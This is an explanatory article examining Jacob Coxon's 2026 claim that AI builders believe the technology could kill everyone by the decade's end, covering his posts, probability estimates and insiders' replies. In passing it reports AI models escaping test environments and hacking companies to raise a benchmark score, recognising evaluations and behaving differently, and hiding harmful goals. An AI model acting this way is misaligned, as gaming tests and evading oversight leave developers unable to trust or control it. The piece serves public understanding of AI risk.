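# Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade

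## Who is Jacob Coxon, and what did he write?

Jacob Coxon is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. He was 27, and few people outside his field had heard of him. He gave his reasons in a thread of seven posts on the social network X, which many people call his letter. In the sentence that was shared much more widely than the rest, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

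Before joining Anthropic, Coxon worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both companies, like Google DeepMind, are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Since decades before these firms existed, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control, resist attempts to switch it off and leave humanity no way to recover. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that intelligence does not come with a drive for self-preservation.

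Coxon contributed first-hand testimony to an old argument. He had spent three years among people who build AI systems, and he reported what they believe. His report could be accurate without their fear being justified.

### From the Olympiad to pretraining

The fullest account of Coxon's life is ChinaTechNews.com's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Coxon is the son of a professor of medieval German literature. At his preparatory school in Oxford, he came across *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016, still a teenager, he watched Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top player of the board game Go. He won a silver medal for the United Kingdom at the International Mathematical Olympiad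 that year and a bronze the next. Three of his teammates later worked at AI labs.

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge and graduated in 2020, just as OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that showed how much a system could improve just by training on more data. He then lived among London's rationalists, a community that values explicit reasoning, and tried commodity trading, applying statistical models to energy prices. An acquaintance remembered him as constantly weighing different careers.

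Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to the field. He came to specialise in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from vast amounts of it. Later stages shape how the model behaves. Will DePue, a former colleague, said that "Jacob is building the brain" and that someone else trains the brain how to act. Coxon's projects included GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best-known models, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, which relays reporting by Business Insider.

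Coxon knows first-hand how a lab makes a model more capable, but he did not work on safety and has no special findings on whether anyone can control a far more capable model. He is a better witness to what people inside the labs say to each other. DePue called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did and was never their loudest critic, which is some reason to trust his account of what they think.

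Accounts disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. TechSpot says he joined OpenAI in July 2023 and Anthropic in July 2026, which would mean he spent at most ten weeks at Anthropic. ChinaTechNews.com says he moved in May. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he was there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, which at Anthropic happens after six months. Those figures fit a start in May but not July, so four months is the best estimate. That also means he spent nearly all of his three years in the industry at OpenAI.

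He had moved to Anthropic partly because he thought it was more open about the dangers. Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Coxon took his worries to his managers and considered switching to safety work, but decided that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague, encouraged him to leave during a walk across the Berkeley campus. On the day he posted the thread, Coxon told his colleagues that he feared human extinction unless the world coordinated. He then posted it from a park bench in San Francisco, to an account with fewer than a hundred followers.

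### The seven posts

Coxon began by saying he had resigned because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that he had done pretraining research at both companies, and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives".

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better, and so on. Fortune (2026) had reported in June on a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who argued that their company was heading that way. They wrote that Claude already produced more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase. But code is only part of AI research, and the process is not fully self-improving while engineers still direct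 the work. Once AI does the research without them, people have much less time to notice a mistake before the next, stronger system arrives, which is why much of the alarm in Coxon's opening comes from the word "self-improving".

Coxon warned readers not to underestimate the technology. He wrote that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to "hack anything", to transform any field overnight and to "acquire real power and resources". He added that everyone had seen progress in each of these and that it was not slowing down. He gave no examples, though there were some for hacking and research. Anthropic's own Mythos model had already proved capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI briefed the press that same day on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. The acquisition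 of power and resources is much harder to document, and a general catastrophe would seem to depend on it most.

The famous sentence appears in the third post. Coxon immediately denied that it was a "marketing stunt". He argued that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers understate their fears to the press so as to "sound sensible", and said he had heard the same people "express fear privately". He added that no other human activity is as dangerous. The famous sentence has no "some" or "many" in it, but PBS reported that "some working on AI development" hold the belief it describes.

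Coxon also didn't give a probability. People in the field often do, and they call their personal estimate of how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published the day after the thread, mentioned figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Such figures are hard to compare because they may cover different outcomes, such as only human extinction or also a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, and different periods, from the next ten years to the whole future. They are also judgments, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

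At first, outsiders had only Coxon's word that people building AI privately feared it could kill everyone, but within hours colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed him.

In the fourth post, Coxon explained why people who truly believe this keep building AI, giving a different reason for each company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes well but see themselves in a race. They think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first, whatever the risk. He based his account of OpenAI on almost three years inside the company and his account of Anthropic on four months. The OpenAI account also complicates the sentence that made him famous, since people who have not taken in the stakes can hardly fear them in earnest.

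In the fifth post, Coxon argued against the Anthropic answer. He wrote that accepting the race and entering the "endgame" is a "hubristic gamble", and that nobody should launch it "from a private company's Slack". He meant the reference to Slack, a workplace chat program, fairly literally. In his interview with the Wall Street Journal, which the Greek outlet To Vima republished, he said that Anthropic's staff discuss their models' powerful capabilities in a Slack channel, and that colleagues across the industry now say "endgame" and "crunchtime" when they talk about the approach of self-improving models. He found it "kind of insane" that such work happens on engineers' laptops in San Francisco, when the Manhattan Project had a bunker in the desert.

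In the same post, Coxon made his one remark on the technical problem, writing that anyone who attempts to "speedrun alignment" should have "extraordinary confidence" that no better course is available. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. With a weak model, developers can read the answers, reward the good ones and correct the rest. This method starts to fail when a model's work goes beyond what they can judge. In video games, a speedrun is an attempt to finish as fast as possible. Nolan describes the labs' version as a hope that more powerful models will work out how to make the next ones safe. Coxon's complaint was about the burden of proof, and about a private company deciding on its own that it had met it, though he did not argue that the approach must fail.

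Coxon's sixth post is more hopeful than the five dark ones before it. He called himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thought that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible. Pacing means deliberately slowing or timing AI development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He was less confident about the rest of the world. He thought preventing a global race might take costly measures, and he named one, a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of models. As he worded it, the ban would let people keep using existing models. He had recently joined more than a thousand other AI researchers in signing a statement that urged governments to coordinate on a means of slowing AI development in case the world should need one.

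Coxon closed by addressing his former colleagues. He asked researchers at the labs to consider what the next few years will actually feel like, and whether they want to start "a superintelligent RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the mind it produces. RL is reinforcement learning, a stage that usually follows pretraining, in which a model tries things and the training process strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers can see that the rewarded behaviour has become more common, but they cannot easily see what the model has come to aim at. Coxon then asked whether researchers should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. Nolan took this as an appeal to follow Coxon's lead, though Coxon did not ask anyone to resign.

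### What he added in interviews

Coxon spent the following days talking to reporters, and he was more precise in the interviews than in the thread. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview carried by To Vima, that the world was on course for many of the most aggressive scenarios, in which "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That date, the end of 2027, refers to a possible loss of control, not to anyone's death. It falls two or three years before the deadline in the thread, depending on whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030. He gave the Journal no probability for it.

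Coxon also made clear that he does not expect today's models to kill anyone. According to the Journal, recent hacks had shown that AI systems can adopt harmful goals and try to hide them from people. Coxon feared that once systems begin to improve on their own, they could advance far enough to refuse commands. He told Anderson Cooper on CNN that nobody has to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet", as TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reported. The headline of his CBS interview, CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, also places the danger in the future. But he told CBS that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator* or other science fiction films, a comparison that most people who worry about AI try to avoid.

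In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, an interview for TIME that The Bhutanese reprinted, Booth (2026) asked Coxon what he had seen. Coxon replied that things are speeding up and that "they're not under control". His answer revealed no secret from inside the lab, and no single discovery made him leave.

Coxon was more specific about control when he spoke to Axios. He said that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Developers test a model to learn how it will behave in use. If the model recognises the test, it may behave differently than it would in use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it used to be. Coxon worries that this is happening just as the models become more powerful.

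He also conceded to Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in order to outlast its competitors. When he said publicly that the company was not acting responsibly, he meant that it was racing. He expected corner-cutting to follow, because a company under pressure to race will "skip steps in the oversight process". His charge against Anthropic is therefore partly a forecast, and the thread is not evidence of particular safety violations there. He also thought that Anthropic's staff sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing on.

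Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because, he says, he only said in public what researchers already say in private. He also dislikes "doomer", which he called "kind of insane" in a remark to TIME quoted by Gizmodo, because anyone can look at what the chief executives have said in public. This is in some tension with his claim in the thread that executives tone themselves down for the press. Both can be true if the executives' public statements are already alarming and their private ones are worse, but outsiders can check only the public statements.

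He also does not treat disaster as settled. He told WIRED that this was "crunch time for humanity", but *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises his warning as conditional, saying that increasingly capable systems could become extraordinarily dangerous if developers fail to solve fundamental safety problems. Coxon also had career plans in case things go better. He might write independent commentary in the manner of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that he admires, or, if no out-of-control AI appears, join an auditing or transparency agency.

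### How far the thread travelled

Fortune (2026) reported that the post had drawn more than 150 million views by 10 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives much lower figures for two earlier resignations: Jan Leike's post drew 6.1 million views when he left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days. Coxon was junior to several of the people who had already given the same warning.

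In the WIRED interview, Coxon put the response to his warning down to "a question of timing", after a summer in which models had broken out of their test environments. Lichtenberg also points to the public's mood. Polls by then found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, so the warning reached people who already disliked AI companies. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one, so the 150 million views are no reason to believe Coxon over Leike or Sharma, or to believe any of the three.

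## What exactly does the claim assert?

Coxon's claim is about what other people believe, so evidence for it has to be about their beliefs. Many readers missed this. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attributed the prediction to Coxon himself, then objected that he had shared no emails or screenshots and had named no project that anyone could shut down. Emails might show what his colleagues believe, but a dangerous project would only bear on whether they are right to believe it.

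The belief Coxon attributes to the people building AI is also less clear than it looks, because nearly every phrase in his claim can be read in a mild or a drastic sense.

### Phrase by phrase

"The people building AI" might be anyone from a new recruit to a chief executive. Coxon had executives and senior researchers in mind, since he mentioned both two sentences later. He can't have meant all of them, given what he wrote about OpenAI in his next post. Reporters' wording varied from "some" at PBS to "many of the people developing AI" at AfroTech (2026). Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, attributed the belief to the labs themselves, which changes the claim because companies can have policies on extinction but not fears about it. "Many" fits the thread best, and Goedecke also uses it to defend the sentence in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*.

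"Earnestly believe" could describe a researcher who puts 5% beside human extinction in a survey and doesn't think about it until the next one. It could also describe a researcher who has worked through how extinction might happen and would defend the number to a colleague. Coxon's remark that people express fear privately, when nobody has asked them for a number, suggests he meant the second kind.

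Most of the confusion comes from the word "could". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) took it in its weakest sense, as a "non-zero chance". In that sense the claim is unremarkable, since there is also a non-zero chance that an asteroid kills everyone this decade. "Could" can also mean that something is likely enough to justify action, as when an engineer warns that a bridge could collapse and somebody should close it. Or it can describe an ability. A country's missiles could destroy a foreign city tonight, though few people who live there expect it. Coxon may have partly meant that AI will be able to kill everyone by the end of the decade, whether or not it ever does.

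Coxon rephrased the claim when he told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are on record that they "expect the potential for human extinction". Expecting the potential for extinction is much weaker than expecting extinction. Amrith Ramkumar, who had interviewed Coxon for the Wall Street Journal, likewise said in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that people with these fears attach probabilities to them and are "not saying it's a high probability necessarily".

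The same gloss suggests that Coxon meant "kill us all" literally. His colleagues may mean something broader. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models whose output people cannot easily check, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). PBS's wording was even broader. It wrote that AI could "threaten human life", which would include a pandemic that killed one person in ten and left more than seven billion people alive.

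The end of the decade is the end of 2029 as most people count, or the end of 2030 if decades start with a year ending in 1. Both are less than ten years away. But Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, changed the deadline to ten years, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, changed it to 2036, a date Coxon never mentioned.

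### Three readings of the whole

Together, these choices give three versions of the claim. The 1% and 10% are round numbers that make the versions testable, and nothing in the thread specifies them.

| Phrase | Weak reading | Middle reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people building AI | Some researchers | Many researchers, including senior ones | Most researchers and most executives |
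| earnestly believe | Do not rule it out | Have thought about it and would defend an estimate | Hold a firm estimate and treat it as a reason to act |
| could | A chance above zero | A chance of at least 1% | A chance of at least 10% |
| kill us all | Any catastrophe with mass deaths | Extinction, or an outcome about as bad | The death of every human |
| by the end of the decade | AI has the ability by the end of 2030 | It happens by the end of 2030 | It happens by the end of 2029 |

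A few named employees are enough to confirm the weak reading, and Marks, who wrote that it "could happen in the next few years", is one. To refute that reading, someone would have to show that nobody at the labs takes the possibility seriously. So the weak reading is true, but it was true long before Coxon resigned and would not have alarmed many people.

The middle reading needs better evidence, ideally an anonymous survey of everyone who does research at the frontier labs, asking about one defined outcome by one date, with few people declining to answer. If a large share of them, including senior staff, put the probability at 1% or more, that would confirm the reading. If nearly all put it much lower, or if the worried ones were thinking of the 2040s, the reading would be false. Private messages from before the thread would also help. Public replies to the thread help less, because people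 who agree with a viral post have more reason to reply than people who are indifferent to it.

The same survey could settle the strong reading, which requires that majorities of both researchers and executives put the chance of AI killing everyone before 2030 at 10% or more. Coxon's own description of OpenAI is evidence against this reading. If many people at one of the largest labs have not absorbed the stakes, it is unlikely that a majority across the industry holds a firm estimate that high.

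None of the three versions comes close to "AI will probably kill us all". Even at the strong reading's 10%, believers would think survival nine times as likely as extinction. Most headlines kept the word "could", but Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented a stated probability as a threat. A threat implies that somebody intends the harm or will cause it unless they get their way, whereas Anthropic's researchers had described an accident they feared.

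Another common mistake was to combine two people's statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade". Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon. On PBS News Hour, anchor Geoff Bennett also spoke as if the 10% were Coxon's.

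### From ten years to the end of the decade

Chen's version overstates the danger, on the simplest assumption, by a factor of about three. Suppose the risk is 10% over ten years and equally high in each of them. The chance of surviving all ten years is then 0.9, which means a risk of about 1.05% a year. From the day of the thread to the end of 2029 is roughly 3.3 years, so the risk in that period is

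1 − 0.9^(3.3/10) ≈ 3.4%.

Using 4.3 years in the exponent gives about 4.4% for the end of 2030. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so these figures are minimums if the risk is spread evenly over time. They fit the middle reading but are well below what the strong one requires.

But the risk is almost certainly not spread evenly over time. NDTV reported that Hubinger thinks the danger from present models is low and worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. On that view, there is little risk of extinction until such a system exists, and much more afterwards. It makes more sense to multiply the chance that superintelligence arrives before the deadline by the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone before the deadline.

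Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving before the deadline, and a 20% chance of killing everyone by then if it does, puts the overall risk at 10%, which is enough for the strong reading. Someone who agrees about the 20% but sees only a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives in time puts the risk at 2%. They agree on how dangerous superintelligence is, but their estimates differ by a factor of five because they have different timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a given level.

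Disagreement about the 20% also matters. If superintelligence were 90% likely to be fatal, even the person with the slower timeline would arrive at 9%. But that would raise the risk for the 2030s and 2040s just as much. The main reason to single out this decade is the forecast of when superintelligence comes. Converting Hubinger's ten-year figure into a figure for 2030 therefore requires knowing his timeline. Most of his 10% may fall before the deadline if he expects superintelligence around 2028, but hardly any does if he expects it around 2034.

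The calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, such as people using a weaker AI to make a weapon. It also leaves out the time a system would need to kill people after it appeared. A system that first appeared in November 2029 would have only weeks before the year ended. In Ramkumar's account of the interview, Coxon expected major risks late in 2027 or in 2028, and possible extinction only after that, which leaves a year or two for extinction to follow.

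### Why one p(doom) is not comparable with another

In its article on the extinction debate, Axios listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's 20% and the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives to things going "really, really badly". These figures can't be used to rank how worried the three men are, because Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, was talking about extinction, while Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes that people would survive.

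Hinton's estimate also has a deadline, which Axios left out. It covers three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. Spread evenly, 20% over thirty years is about 0.7% a year, while Hubinger's 10% over ten years is 1.05% a year. So the upper end of Hinton's range implies a lower risk by 2030 than Hubinger's figure, even though it is twice as large. Other people give no deadline, and even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over an unlimited future. Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, put his p(doom) at 50% for "an undefined time period", in a statement quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*.

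Asking about a different event can change an estimate as much as asking a different person. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). Newspapers also quoted him at 50%, but that was his estimate for a broader event, humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. In Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?*, a group of AI specialists likewise gave 3% to extinction from AI, but 12% to AI causing the death of at least a tenth of the world's population before 2100.

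Some estimates are also conditional. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, put the risk at 50% if somebody creates superintelligence. His figure corresponds to the second factor in the calculation above, without the first. Someone who accepts it and sees a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2030 would put the resulting risk by then at no more than 5%.

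A person's estimate may reflect other people's judgment as well as their own. Hinton has said that his own impression, before he takes account of what other experts think, is above 50%. His figure of 10% to 20% allows for the possibility that they are right and he is wrong. A colleague who reports only a gut feeling may therefore sound more frightened than Hinton without being so.

### What can 10% mean for something that has never happened?

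Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief, because he has no records of similar cases like those an insurer uses to estimate that a house has a 1% chance of burning down. Someone who sincerely holds that belief should find extinction within ten years about as plausible as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. An ordinary bet could not test whether someone holds it, because no one could collect the winnings after extinction.

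Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. Nobody can consistently think extinction by 2030 is more likely than extinction by 2036, or than a wider class of catastrophes that includes it. One can also check whether the things a person calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten, using questions that will be settled sooner, such as what AI will be able to do next year. A good record on those questions is some reason to listen to the person about extinction, though perhaps not a strong one, because the skill may not carry over.

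Nobody can test a single estimate of 10% by waiting. If AI hasn't killed everyone by January 2031, that will be consistent with both an estimate of 10% and one of 0.01%. The difference between 10% and 15% means very little, but the difference between 10% and 0.01% matters because people would insist on precautions against a 10% risk and might reasonably ignore a 0.01% risk.

Axios observed that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an aircraft maker would base its estimate on test flights and accident statistics. It is still a useful guide to what to do, since a passenger who learned that the figure mostly reflected ignorance would be no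 more willing to board. Ignorance does make the estimate easier to change, which is a reason to fund research before the flight.

### Is the danger too vague to assess?

Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling systems with many interacting agents and is in favour of regulating AI, thinks that the claim fails at an earlier stage. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula:

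risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

The hazard is the probability of the harmful event, the exposure is the value of what it could destroy, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage what is exposed. The exposure is easy to specify, since it is all human life from some date onwards. Benthall finds the hazard harder, because "AI" covers too many things to have a probability. He considers Newport's narrower candidate, language-model agents that work unsupervised for long periods with dangerous tools, and asks how long the periods would be and how dangerous the tools.

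Benthall argues that when somebody does describe a route to extinction, the hazard is something other than AI, such as a virus that an AI helped a terrorist to design or nuclear weapons launched by rogue agents. Whether a virus could kill everyone is, in his view, a question for biologists, and people who test language models have no special knowledge of it. If such a virus is possible, somebody may eventually make it without AI, so he thinks anyone seriously worried should be demanding investment in public health. He also objects to Marks's phrase, asking what could be *similarly* bad to human extinction.

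If people permanently lost control of their future to machines, they might survive but have no way to recover, and many who worry about AI consider that comparable to extinction. Benthall partly anticipates this argument when he discusses Hinton's fear that AI would dominate humanity. He replies that survival is then no longer at stake, and that the evidence should come from the history of domination and from studies of how easily people could sabotage an AI's supply of power and parts.

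Benthall's point about the virus is weaker against a claim with a deadline. He allows that AI might bring the virus sooner than people could without it, and that difference could determine whether it arrives this decade. If AI makes the work easy enough for thousands of people to attempt, it also raises the chance that one of them succeeds. AI is then a cause of the risk even though the virus does the killing, much as a gun shop can add to a town's murders by selling the weapons.

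A vague risk can also be a large one. Someone who can't say which of ten routes leads to disaster may still have good reason to think that one of them does, and each further route can only add to the total risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive as a credible near-term risk that deserves urgent research and precautions. This answers the suggestion that it's fine to ignore a danger until someone defines it exactly. But it doesn't show that the chance is 1%, and someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller can accept the principle and still do nothing.

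Benthall's argument is strongest on what anybody should do next. A health ministry can prepare for an engineered virus, and a power company can work out how to cut off a data centre, but neither can do much with the claim that AI could kill everyone.

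## Did people inside the AI companies agree with him?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's claim 83 minutes after it appeared on X. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". When Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies two days later, his post had 40.2 million views and the post he was answering had 24.1 million.

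Unlike Coxon, Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and had no departure to justify. His comments about the missing plan also reflected badly on his own department. It is less clear whom he meant by "we". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* took it to mean Anthropic's staff, but he could as easily have meant the alignment researchers he works with.

He later clarified that he considers the risk from current models low, as Maxwell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. He kept his 10% estimate but made clear that it was about superintelligence. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, the figure is his own, not Anthropic's.

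The 10% figure annoyed some engineers. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. But Coxon's claim was about what people in the industry believe, and Hubinger's figure is evidence of at least his own belief.

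### Seven more replies

Reporters picked up replies from at least seven other current or recent employees below executive level. (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that he mostly agreed with Coxon.)

| Person | Employer and role | Affirms that extinction is possible? | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science lead | Yes | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
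| Samuel Marks | Anthropic, leads a team on overseeing AI models | Yes, "or similarly bad outcomes" | None | "In the next few years" |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic safety team until late August 2026 | Yes | None | None for extinction |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, technical staff; formerly Google DeepMind | Not outright | None | None |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic, technical staff | By implication | None | None |
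| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | Leaves it open | Says he doesn't know | None |
| Julie Steele | OpenAI, safety team | Not outright; wants a slowdown | None | None |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, research scientist until June 2026 | By implication | None | None |

Marks made the broadest claims about the industry. He wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something about as bad, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The remark about seniority is the most useful part of any of the replies, because a survey could check it and it supports what Coxon had written about executives and senior researchers. Marks also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

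Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Lichtenberg counted him among Anthropic's safety researchers, but Benton had left two weeks earlier and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects that people may share the world with agents smarter than any human "within the next couple of years", and writes that humanity "may not survive this transition". He also thinks Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face. Because Benton had already left Anthropic when Coxon resigned, his views are weaker evidence than Hubinger's or Marks's of what the people who stay think.

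Wang, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". But Wang was quoting Coxon's first post, in which Coxon accused both companies of racing and gambling with people's lives, not his third, which contained the sentence about extinction. Wang's peers may share Coxon's alarm about the race but not his fear that everyone could die by 2030. Wang also wrote that there is no viable scientific plan yet for the risks of recursively self-improving AI, which is similar to Hubinger's admission about superintelligence.

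In a reply to another X user, Thomas wrote that he would burn his Anthropic shares for "a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive", that he expected a great many colleagues across the industry would too, and that they were scared and not marketing anything. The 1% is the improvement in the odds he would give up his shares for, and he didn't say how likely he thought people were to die.

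Wolfe, at OpenAI, responded to Hubinger's post with more reserve. He didn't know what probability he would give to "literal extinction", but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and thought humanity would be quite lucky to avoid them all at the current "frankly terrifying pace". He did not endorse Coxon's sentence. Steele, also at OpenAI, wrote that she too thought the industry needed to slow down, but someone could hold that view because of cyberattacks alone.

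Turner wrote that "Jacob is right" and that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He said that thinking about how to stop that had been "literally my day job" at Google DeepMind. He was quoting Coxon's sentence, but he changed "the people building AI" to "many researchers", which is easier to defend.

Five of the eight (Hubinger, Marks, Wang, Thomas and Turner) spoke about their colleagues as well as themselves. Their testimony matters more than the personal estimates because Coxon's claim was about a group. Wolfe and Steele, the two at OpenAI, spoke only for themselves, so the evidence for his claim is weakest for OpenAI's staff, the group he was most doubtful about.

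### Did anyone endorse the date?

None of the eight repeated "by the end of the decade" in their own words. Marks came closest with "the next few years", since the end of 2029 was a little over three years away. Benton gave a date for AI smarter than any human, but not for extinction. Wolfe had written in July that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, plausible within two years, but that too is a date for a possible cause of extinction, not for extinction itself.

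Hubinger and Turner both said Coxon was right when responding to the post that contains his deadline, but neither appears to have accepted the deadline itself. Turner left it out when he restated the claim, and Hubinger seems to have deliberately attached his 10% to a different period, which runs to September 2036. Overall, three of the eight plainly affirmed that humanity could die out, and two more implied it. One gave a time frame that roughly matches Coxon's, but nobody gave a probability for the end of the decade.

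Much of the coverage missed this difference, partly because Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade", Coxon to mean the 2020s and Hubinger to mean the next ten years. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, wrote that the alignment lead had put extinction at "over 10% this decade", which cut most of the ten years Hubinger had allowed. Chen made the same mistake with "by 2030", and the CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gave no timeframe. paddo also wrote that Coxon's "colleagues" called the thread broadly accurate, but Lichtenberg attributes that phrase only to Benton.

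The Washington Times changed Marks's post more subtly. Marks had written one sentence about what developers believe could happen and another, giving his own view, about when. The newspaper joined them, so that developers in general appeared to believe extinction could happen "in the next few years". It also left out "or similarly bad outcomes". Anyone who read only that version would think Marks had confirmed nearly all of Coxon's claim, including the deadline.

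### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before the thread, a much larger group of employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that seems to be the statement Coxon had signed. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and had carried out both attacks to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

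The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for pacing all of them together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for this. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

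The open letter from frontier lab employees did not mention extinction or give a date for anything. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks existential risk was left out on purpose, so that people could sign without accepting a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted blunter language and objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He argued that a reader might take it to mean models that hack companies, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

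It may well have been politically worthwhile, but it means that nobody can assume the signatories agree with Coxon's claim. thezvi goes too far when he concludes that many lab employees are "terrified". Their signatures show that they expect AI research to speed up and think people could lose control of the results.

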